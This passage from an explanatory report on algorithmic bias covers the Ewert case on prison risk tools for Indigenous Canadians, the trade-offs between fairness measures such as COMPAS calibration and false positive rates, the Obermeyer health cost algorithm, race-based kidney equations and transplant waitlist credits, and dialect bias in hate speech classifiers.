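At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work at least somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate or profound. Marnie Rice, a co-author of the VRAG, testified for the government that the tools had no cultural bias. The judge found her evidence of little help and barred the service from using the results in Ewert's case. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned his decision because Ewert had not proved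 that the tools were likely to give false results.

### Why doubt was enough for the Supreme Court

In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for Ewert on one point, by seven judges to two. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make its information about prisoners as accurate, current and complete as possible. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, held that this duty covers test results. Checking a score is reasonable when there is credible doubt about it. Ewert therefore had to prove that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check his scores, not that the scores were wrong.

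The service had known of this doubt since 2000, and similar concerns had led it to test other tools and stop using them on Indigenous prisoners. Research on these five tools would have been difficult but feasible. The same law also requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. The government argued that actuarial tools are objective and so protect prisoners from a clinician's prejudice. Wagner thought this made it even more important to ensure the tools were accurate. He added that a tool that fails for one people could also underestimate risk and endanger the public.

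The choice of legal question mattered because the prison service has records on thousands of prisoners, while Ewert had only his own file. Under the appeal court's approach, the service could have protected a tool from challenge by never testing it.

The same evidence was not enough to support Ewert's constitutional claims, which all nine judges rejected. To show that the service had deprived him of liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting risk, and a tool that predicts less well still has some connection. For his equality claim, he had to prove that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment, and Hart's evidence could not show either.

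Justice Malcolm Rowe, joined by Justice Suzanne Côté, read the duty of accuracy more narrowly. In his view, "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record. The service would break the law if it recorded a 98th-percentile score as the 89th, but the law did not require it to study whether the test was valid. He thought a prisoner who objected to the test should ask a court to review a particular decision based on it.

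Rowe also asked how well a tool must predict to count as accurate, and whether the service must validate it separately for Métis prisoners, for women, or for people who live on reserves. The majority left these practical questions open. There is no obvious limit to how many subgroups might need separate validation. Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson, in *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment*, count about 617 First Nations communities in Canada, and few of them could have enough released prisoners for a separate study.

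The majority held that, at a minimum, the service had to research whether and how much the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners if it wished to keep using them. The court granted only a declaration that the service had broken the law, although Ewert has called the ruling an order to stop using the tools until that research was done. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) notes that he would still have to apply for judicial review to challenge any decision about him. Ewert reports that, according to lawyers, staff were still using the tools on some Indigenous clients after the ruling.

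### How a score can fail for another people

An item on a risk assessment can mean something different in another community. Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of substance abuse, which may indicate poor self-control in one group and an attempt to cope with trauma in another. Lee, Hanson and Blais, in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, suggest that "unrelated victim" could mean something else to a person from a more collectivist culture.

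The points may also fit one population better than another. The Static-99R subtracts a point from men released between 40 and 59 and adds one for men under 35, because sexual reoffending generally falls with age. Lee and colleagues tested how well age at release predicted reoffending using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher-risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Age at release had an AUC of 0.62 among white men and 0.51 among Indigenous men, so it had almost no predictive value for the Indigenous men. Only 59 of the 219 Indigenous men in that comparison had reoffended, which makes the estimate rough, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

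Criminal records cause a different problem, because they document decisions by police and courts as well as offences. In the same data, 75% of Indigenous men had four or more earlier sentencing dates, compared with 49% of white men. Lee and colleagues link higher offending to poverty, childhood abuse and colonial policies such as residential schools, which were meant to eliminate Indigenous cultures. They also cite evidence that Indigenous people are more likely to be arrested and receive longer sentences for reasons that include discrimination. The tool adds the same point whether a longer record results from more offending or from discrimination. If police had let the 30-year-old in the earlier example off with a warning once, he could have had three sentencing dates, a score of 3 and an "average" rating.

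Finally, the builders may have left out facts that help predict whether Indigenous prisoners will reoffend. Ewert writes that the government acknowledged at trial a study in which only 2% of Indigenous prisoners who followed their Elders' traditional teachings reoffended. Following the teachings could help predict reoffending even if it doesn't prevent it, because the prisoners who followed them may have been less dangerous to begin with. Researchers would need to check whether adding this fact improves predictions based on the items already in use. Gutierrez and colleagues say that little research has tested culturally specific factors of any kind.

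### How well the tools predict

The tools predict reoffending among Indigenous people, but usually less well than among other people. The table gives the AUC for sexual reoffending in the two groups. The Static-2002R is a 14-item tool related to the Static-99R.

| Tool and study | Indigenous men | Comparison men | AUC, Indigenous | AUC, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, review by Babchishin and colleagues | 319 | 1,269 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
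| Static-2002R, same review | 209 | 955 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Static-99R, Lee and colleagues, 5 years | 599 | 1,375 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Static-99R, Lee and colleagues, 10 years | 375 | 848 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R, Lee and colleagues, 5 years | 173 | 620 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Some of the men appear in both studies, so the rows are not independent, but much larger samples gave similar results. Gutierrez and colleagues describe an analysis of eight common risk factors, including criminal history and substance abuse, among 57,315 Indigenous and 204,977 non-Indigenous offenders. All eight predicted reoffending in the Indigenous group, but six were less accurate than in the non-Indigenous group. Muir, Viljoen and colleagues (2020) followed 299 Indigenous and 445 white young Canadians and found that probation officers' ratings on another tool, the SAVRY, predicted reoffending by Indigenous youths with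 a medium effect.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the Static-99R has "similar accuracy" for Indigenous and white men. Each extra point multiplied the odds of reoffending within five years by 1.21 for Indigenous men and 1.36 for white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AUC also tends to fall when a group's scores lie close together, as the Indigenous men's did in the largest sample. But only 97 Indigenous men had reoffended within five years, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Accuracy was also higher for white men in every overall comparison, so it is safer to describe the Static-99R as somewhat less accurate for Indigenous men.

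Researchers also check whether a score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in each group, which is called calibration, because a tool can rank people badly without exaggerating their risk. Among men who scored 2 on the Static-99R, an estimated 10.2% of Indigenous men and 5.7% of white men reoffended within five years. The tool's published table for high-risk groups predicted 11.3%, which was about right for Indigenous men but nearly double the rate for white men. At ten years the gap between the groups was smaller, 12.0% against 9.7%, and no longer statistically significant. In an Ontario study of a general risk scale, Indigenous people with low scores reoffended more often than predicted.

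Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the concern that the tools overestimate Indigenous people's risk, but they do not cover the PCL-R, which mattered most in Ewert's case. In a 2013 study by Mark Olver and colleagues, the PCL-R's lifestyle and antisocial items (Factor 2) predicted reoffending among both Indigenous and non-Indigenous offenders, while its personality items (Factor 1) did not. If this result holds, using Factor 1 to predict reoffending is a mistake for any offender, and it was a serious one for Ewert because his Factor 1 score was much higher than his Factor 2 score. Hart, Ewert's own expert, gave the study little weight because its sample was small.

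The best argument for keeping the tools is that prison staff may do worse without them. Gutierrez and colleagues report on 64,605 assessments in which staff reviewed a list of facts and then made their own overall judgement. Staff rated 59% of Indigenous offenders as high risk, compared with 38% of others. When criminal history and offence severity were the same, the odds of a high rating were still 1.3 times as high for Indigenous offenders. In a follow-up study, adding up the criminal history items predicted reoffending better than the staff's judgement. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that dropping validated tools would be indefensible without a more accurate replacement. Hanson, a co-author of both this review and the later study, also helped to create the Static-99. Ewert would have recognised Elders assess Indigenous prisoners instead, but he gives no figures for the accuracy of such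 assessments.

### What the prison service has done since the ruling

Indigenous Watchdog, a website that tracks government action on reconciliation, reproduces a recommendation that the service explain publicly in 2019–20 how it would respond to the ruling, and hire independent experts to test all its risk tools on Indigenous offenders. The service replied by pointing to its guidance on considering a prisoner's Aboriginal social history. This guidance may help staff interpret a score, but they cannot use it to determine whether the score is accurate.

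The service later worked with the University of Regina on a four-year project to develop a culturally informed risk assessment, which ended in 2023–24. As of June 2025, seven years after the ruling, the service had begun to examine how to apply the findings and planned to introduce changes in phases, according to the Government of Canada's *2024-25 Reporting on the Calls for Justice 14.1 to 14.13*. Meanwhile, it has made minimum security harder to reach, which makes a mistaken rating more harmful. Its May 2026 briefing says that "in recent years" it has strengthened its assessment of prisoners who seek a transfer there.

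### Why two reasonable tests can disagree

A risk tool can treat two groups equally by one reasonable measure of fairness and very unequally by another. The first measure, which matters to a parole board reading a high score, is how many people with that score reoffend. The second, which matters to a prisoner who will never reoffend, is how likely the tool is to flag him anyway.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, published in 2017. For any group and any threshold:

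FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The formula follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, but half of one group reoffends and only 30% of the other.

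| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. To lower that group's false positive rate to 17% without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 74% of the group's reoffenders.

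A similar dispute began in the United States in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to assess defendants. The investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. Among people who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had medium or high risk scores. Among people who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low risk scores. ProPublica called the score biased against Black people.

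Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both groups. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom it had rated medium or high. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's because the base rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, Chouldechova's formula gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants (1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72) and 23% for white defendants (0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52). If COMPAS had had a PPV of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.36 in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 43% and 27%, so most of the gap came from the difference in base rates.

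Moving the threshold cannot remove the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also from 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that it arises in the risk scores themselves, without any threshold. Their three conditions were that the score is calibrated in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score must equal the base rate, p, so (1−p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1−p) × (1−y). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation in both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. An imperfect score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal.

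Some statisticians object to treating unequal false positive rates as proof of bias, since the rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose police start arresting many harmless people from the first group in the table, and the tool correctly rates 500 of them as low risk. The group now has 1,000 non-reoffenders and still only 200 false flags, so its false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%. The rate falls even though the tool scores everyone in the original group as before and the police have behaved worse.

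This is a good reason not to judge a tool by that rate alone. Calibration is not enough either when a high score means more time in prison, because the tool's errors then harm people who would not have reoffended. In the Canadian data, 16.2% of Indigenous men and 11.9% of white men sexually reoffended within five years. With these base rates, even a perfectly calibrated tool would probably flag a larger share of Indigenous men than of white men among those who would never reoffend. That difference would do much less harm if a high score brought better treatment and no extra time in custody.

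### When the records are biased too

All these calculations use base rates from official records. An arrest shows that police suspected someone and acted on it, and many offences never lead to one. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people released from prison commit a new offence in each of two communities. Police catch half of the offenders in the first community and three quarters in the second, which they patrol more heavily. The recorded base rates are then 20% and 30%, although the actual rate is 40% in both.

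Suppose a tool correctly gives both communities the same scores. A researcher who compares the scores with the records will find more recorded reoffending in the second community at the same score, and will conclude that the tool underestimates that community's risk. If the developers then adjust the tool, they will raise the scores of people whose only difference is that police watch them more closely. The false positive rates are also unreliable, because a person who reoffends without being caught counts as a non-reoffender. If the tool rated that person high-risk, the researcher will wrongly count the rating as a false positive.

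This limits what the Canadian calibration results can prove. Indigenous men with the same Static-99R score may have reoffended more often, or police and prosecutors may have been more likely to pursue them, or both. Gutierrez and colleagues add that discrimination could also explain why the tools rank Indigenous people less accurately, since biased arrests and convictions make it harder to distinguish high-risk from low-risk people. The recorded base rate could also be too low where victims distrust the police and do not report crimes.

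How much this matters depends on which outcome researchers count. Parole officers have wide discretion over whether to send someone back to prison for breaking a release condition, and Indigenous people are more likely to have their parole revoked. A conviction for serious violence depends less on one official's discretion, though someone must still report the crime and police must solve it. Researchers can therefore repeat a test with several outcomes and see whether the gap between groups is smaller for those that depend less on discretion. They also need to examine the tool's inputs, because heavier policing gives people longer criminal records, which raise their scores the next time they are assessed.

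## A US health programme that used cost to stand for need

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Each patient gets extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses who coordinate their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to help choose who gets a place.

In the Canadian prison case, police and court records did not reliably show who had reoffended. The American insurers' spending records were reliable, but the hospitals wanted to know how ill patients were. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score from a widely used program.

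### How the score selected patients

The program used a patient's insurance claims from the past year, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. They trained it on national data to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient fell between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent their doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

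Health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, but nobody can observe in advance who those patients are, so they assumed it would be the sickest. The bias came from the developers' further assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

### Comparing illness at equal scores

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial system closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the insurance claims and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested whether a given score corresponded to the same amount of illness in both groups:

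E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here H is the patient's actual health in the year the score covers, R is the score, and E is the average. This calibration test uses health as the outcome instead of cost, which the developers had chosen to predict.

The program gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

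The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why an accurate forecast understated need

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

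Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Black patients also trust the health care system less on average, partly because of past abuses, and some doctors treat them differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

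Spending reflects both how ill people are and how easily they get care. It is a reasonable guide to illness where everyone sees a doctor when ill. Suppose that care costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and that the software predicts every bill perfectly. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five then both have a forecast of $8,000. If the programme's threshold is $8,000, a Black patient with four illnesses has a forecast of $6,400 and does not qualify. More data or a better learning algorithm would not help, because the cost forecasts are already correct.

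The problem extended beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found racial bias in a nationally representative survey of medical spending, and models trained on the survey inherited it.

### Checks that the program would have passed

A 2016 evaluation by the Society of Actuaries compared how accurately ten widely used programs, including this one, predicted cost. The program did well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration separately by race, but used the developers' own target of cost, would have found almost nothing wrong.

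An auditor using the impact ratio, which compares selection rates, would also have missed the problem, because the program selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the automatic selections. Their average spending was also higher, at $8,442 compared with $7,540 for white patients. But they had an average of 1.9 active illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so both their selection rate and their spending should have been higher still.

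Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the program as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered. Obermeyer has since co-written a guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which is quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). According to the guide, programs with the wrong target are "far more common" than programs that have the right target but predict it poorly for underserved groups. If the target is biased, adding or removing race as an input does not fix the bias.

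### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. They used the same method for all three, left out race, and changed only the target. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The last three columns show the share of all costs or illnesses that belonged to patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

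| Target | Black share of highest-risk patients | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at identifying patients with high total costs, but the patients it identified accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which these programmes can hope to reduce.

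None of the models came close to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share that far, but that figure comes from the simulation, which used illnesses that a hospital could not have known about in advance. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target, at least with these data.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the system. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. A correction that works in one set of hospitals may not work in another.

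Doctors had corrected little of the bias. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample in its programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the Black share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

### Is illness a better target than cost?

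One defence of the developers is that cost is easy to measure. Insurers already record it for every patient, while *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) points out that "health needs" is an ambiguous concept and hard to quantify. Some health systems also want to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost to stand for need from those who want to find expensive patients. If expensive patients are the intended target, the racial gap follows from the policy itself, and the developers would have to defend giving people less help because they had received less care before.

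Even a hospital that cares only about money has reason not to train its model to predict total cost. Care management saves money by preventing emergencies, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The model trained on avoidable costs identified more of the preventable spending than the model trained on total costs, and about 50% more Black patients.

A more serious objection is that illness records are biased too. Staff enter diagnosis codes mainly for billing, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows the effect with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

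Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) and so probably had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in illness was wider than the count of chronic conditions suggests, and the missing diagnoses do not weaken the study's finding. However, a model retrained on diagnoses will still underestimate some people's need. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are a useful check because they depend less on a doctor's judgement, although they are available only for patients who have been tested.

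The hospital wants to know who would benefit from the programme, and even perfect illness records would not quite measure that. A patient whose diabetes is controlled by good care looks healthy in next year's data but might become very ill without that care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels cannot completely solve this problem. To find out who benefits, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without a place in the programme.

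### The race multiplier in the kidney equation

The developers of the cost score left race out, and their mistaken assumption that cost reflected need was hard to see. In the standard equations for kidney function, by contrast, any doctor could see the assumption about race.

Kidney function is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function. In 1999 researchers added an adjustment for Black patients. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), one common equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210 and another by 1.159.

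The adjustment came from studies that found higher creatinine levels in Black people, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the studies included few Black patients and that the theory was false. The equations applied the resulting average to everyone recorded as Black, whatever their build or ancestry.

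The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, patients can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would be 18 without the multiplier gets 21.8 after multiplying by 1.210, and so cannot start accruing time. The unadjusted result has to fall to about 16.5 before the adjusted one reaches 20. If the unadjusted result falls by 3 points a year, the patient starts accruing waiting time about 14 months later than a white patient with the same blood test, age and sex.

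In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the equations. Its members included two African American patients, according to the foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. In 2021 the task force unanimously recommended a new equation without race. The multiplier had been publicly known and in use for more than 20 years, so openness alone did not get it corrected quickly.

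The case for removing race is not simple here, because the equations were designed to estimate the right quantity, actual kidney function. If race helps to predict it, leaving race out makes the estimates less accurate. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* argues that anyone who wants to remove race from a risk formula should explain why the social benefit exceeds the harm to patient care. The *Playbook* also accepts race as an input when the target is sound.

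Much depends on which error does more harm. An estimate of kidney function that is too high delays a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. The task force also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, alongside creatinine, which gives doctors more information about the individual patient and less reason to rely on a group average.

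### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant programmes, banned race-based estimates for its purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. In December 2022 the board voted unanimously to correct their waiting times. Each kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to search its list for patients whom the old equations had delayed and to request credit for the lost time (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

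Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in March 2026. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates were credited with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then gradually declined. Transplants among other candidates did not change significantly, which makes a general increase a less likely explanation for the rise. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney. One man, Craig Merritt, told the American Kidney Fund, in *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*, that he got his transplant a few days after learning of a four-year credit.

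Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some may not have been diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and that some transplant centres had more resources than others to search for old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covered 274 eligible Black patients at one centre, of whom 109 received credit and 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. People who had seen doctors least often were therefore likely to have the least proof of the delay, much as they had the lowest costs in the insurance data.

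The network has since tightened its rules, requiring programmes from 10 September 2025 to have written procedures for confirming a patient's race, searching for old records and telling patients the outcome, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). Hospitals could not have made these corrections if they had deleted race from their records as well as from the equation.

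Making the transplant waiting list fairer helps only the patients who reach it. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) reports that nearly half of Americans with kidney failure whose doctors refer them for a transplant never begin the required evaluation.

### Health algorithms in 2025 and 2026

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based formulas, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Even for kidney function, health systems have differed in how they adopted the 2021 equation, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for decisions about medicines. In the United Kingdom,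 critics have also questioned an ethnicity correction in kidney estimates, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review.

A hospital can find a race multiplier by reading the formula, but it needs the scores, the patients' later health and their race to find a badly chosen target. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, warns that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight to detect such inequities, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. That leaves much of the checking to the executives who buy the software. Runquist wants them to demand transparency from vendors and audit products before purchase, and offers sample contract clauses. The available evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups, and the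 2019 study's main analysis compared only Black and white patients.

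## Content moderation by people and software that do not know the dialect

Social media companies use software to find posts that break their rules, and pay reviewers to judge many of the posts it finds. The software learns from people's opinions about whether a post is offensive, and those people may not speak the way its author does. If they misread a dialect, the software will learn to misread it too. This differs from the health program in the previous case, which learned from accurate bills that measured the wrong thing. The company can then remove a community's harmless posts and leave up abuse aimed at that community.

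### How a moderation classifier is trained

A company writes guidelines that define, for example, hate speech, then collects posts and pays raters to label them. Several raters often label the same post, and the company usually keeps only the majority's answer. It then trains a model called a classifier to predict that answer from the text.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used a typical design. A neural network turns a tweet into a list of numbers, h, and calculates the probability of each label:

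p(label | tweet) ∝ exp(Wh + b)

The sign ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts W, b and the network itself. The penalty for each tweet is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the raters' label. If the raters called a tweet offensive, a model that gave that label a probability of 0.2 gets a penalty of 1.61, while one that gave it 0.9 gets 0.11. Training can lower the penalty only by raising the probability of the raters' label, even if the raters misunderstood the tweet.

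Companies then use the scores to sort posts. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes a Facebook tool that estimates how likely a post is to break the rules on terrorism. Specialised reviewers see the highest-scoring posts first, and the system can remove or hide a post without human review if its confidence level is high enough. The reviewers' decisions can also become labels for training later classifiers.

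A classifier can absorb its builders' norms before anyone labels a post. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* summarises a press report on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's rules required reviewers to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". A rater who applied those rules perfectly would teach a classifier the same distinction. The choice of posts to label also matters, because developers who search for insulting words will also collect friendly uses of them and then depend on the raters to tell the difference.

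### Tweets in African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many Black Americans use, though not always. Some of its everyday expressions sound rude to outsiders. Sap and colleagues tested a few on Perspective, a public tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, scored 95%.

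They then examined two sets of tweets widely used to train classifiers. Thomas Davidson and colleagues published about 25,000 tweets in 2017, which they found by starting from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published about 100,000 tweets in 2018. Five crowdworkers labelled each of these as hateful, abusive, spam or none of the three.

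Twitter did not record its users' race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both datasets, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to have an "offensive" or "abusive" label. The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. "Wrongly cleared" in the table means the classifier chose "neither" or "none" for a tweet to which the raters had given another label.

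| Training data and measure | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 2017 tweets: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 tweets: wrongly cleared | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 tweets: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| 2018 tweets: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 tweets: wrongly cleared | 4.2% | 30.5% |

On the 2017 data, the classifier was more accurate for AAE even though it wrongly classified nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive. Raters had labelled 77% of that dataset offensive, and the label was especially common for AAE. So few AAE tweets were labelled inoffensive that mistakes about them hardly affected the classifier's overall accuracy for AAE.

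These false positive rates probably understate the problem. Raters from the same pool labeled the test tweets, so if a rater and the classifier both misread a friendly tweet as offensive, the test counted the classifier as correct.

Inferring dialect from a tweet's words could distort the results, because a swear word could make a tweet look both more like African American English and more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. On average, the classifier trained on the 2017 data rated tweets by Black users 20.0% likely to be offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users. This gap is smaller than the twofold gap between dialects, but it does not depend on inferring dialect from words. The researchers assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, and they acknowledged that checking this would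 require deep knowledge of each community's norms.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of the five datasets they tested, including one from 2017 that Davidson and Weber had helped to create.

#### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether raters would judge 1,351 tweets differently if they knew the dialect. Separate groups of crowdworkers saw each tweet alone, with its estimated dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet.

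| Share of ratings of AAE tweets that were "yes" | Tweet alone | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of potential offence to others, but only the prompt about race significantly changed what raters said about their own reactions. Since the tweets were the same, the original "offensive" ratings were partly due to the raters' lack of information about the author.

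The experiment does not establish which labels were right. About 75% of the raters were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels from AAE speakers would have been a better standard. The researchers also measured only the change in labels, so it is unclear how much fairer a classifier trained on the new labels would be.

### Tests of newer moderation models

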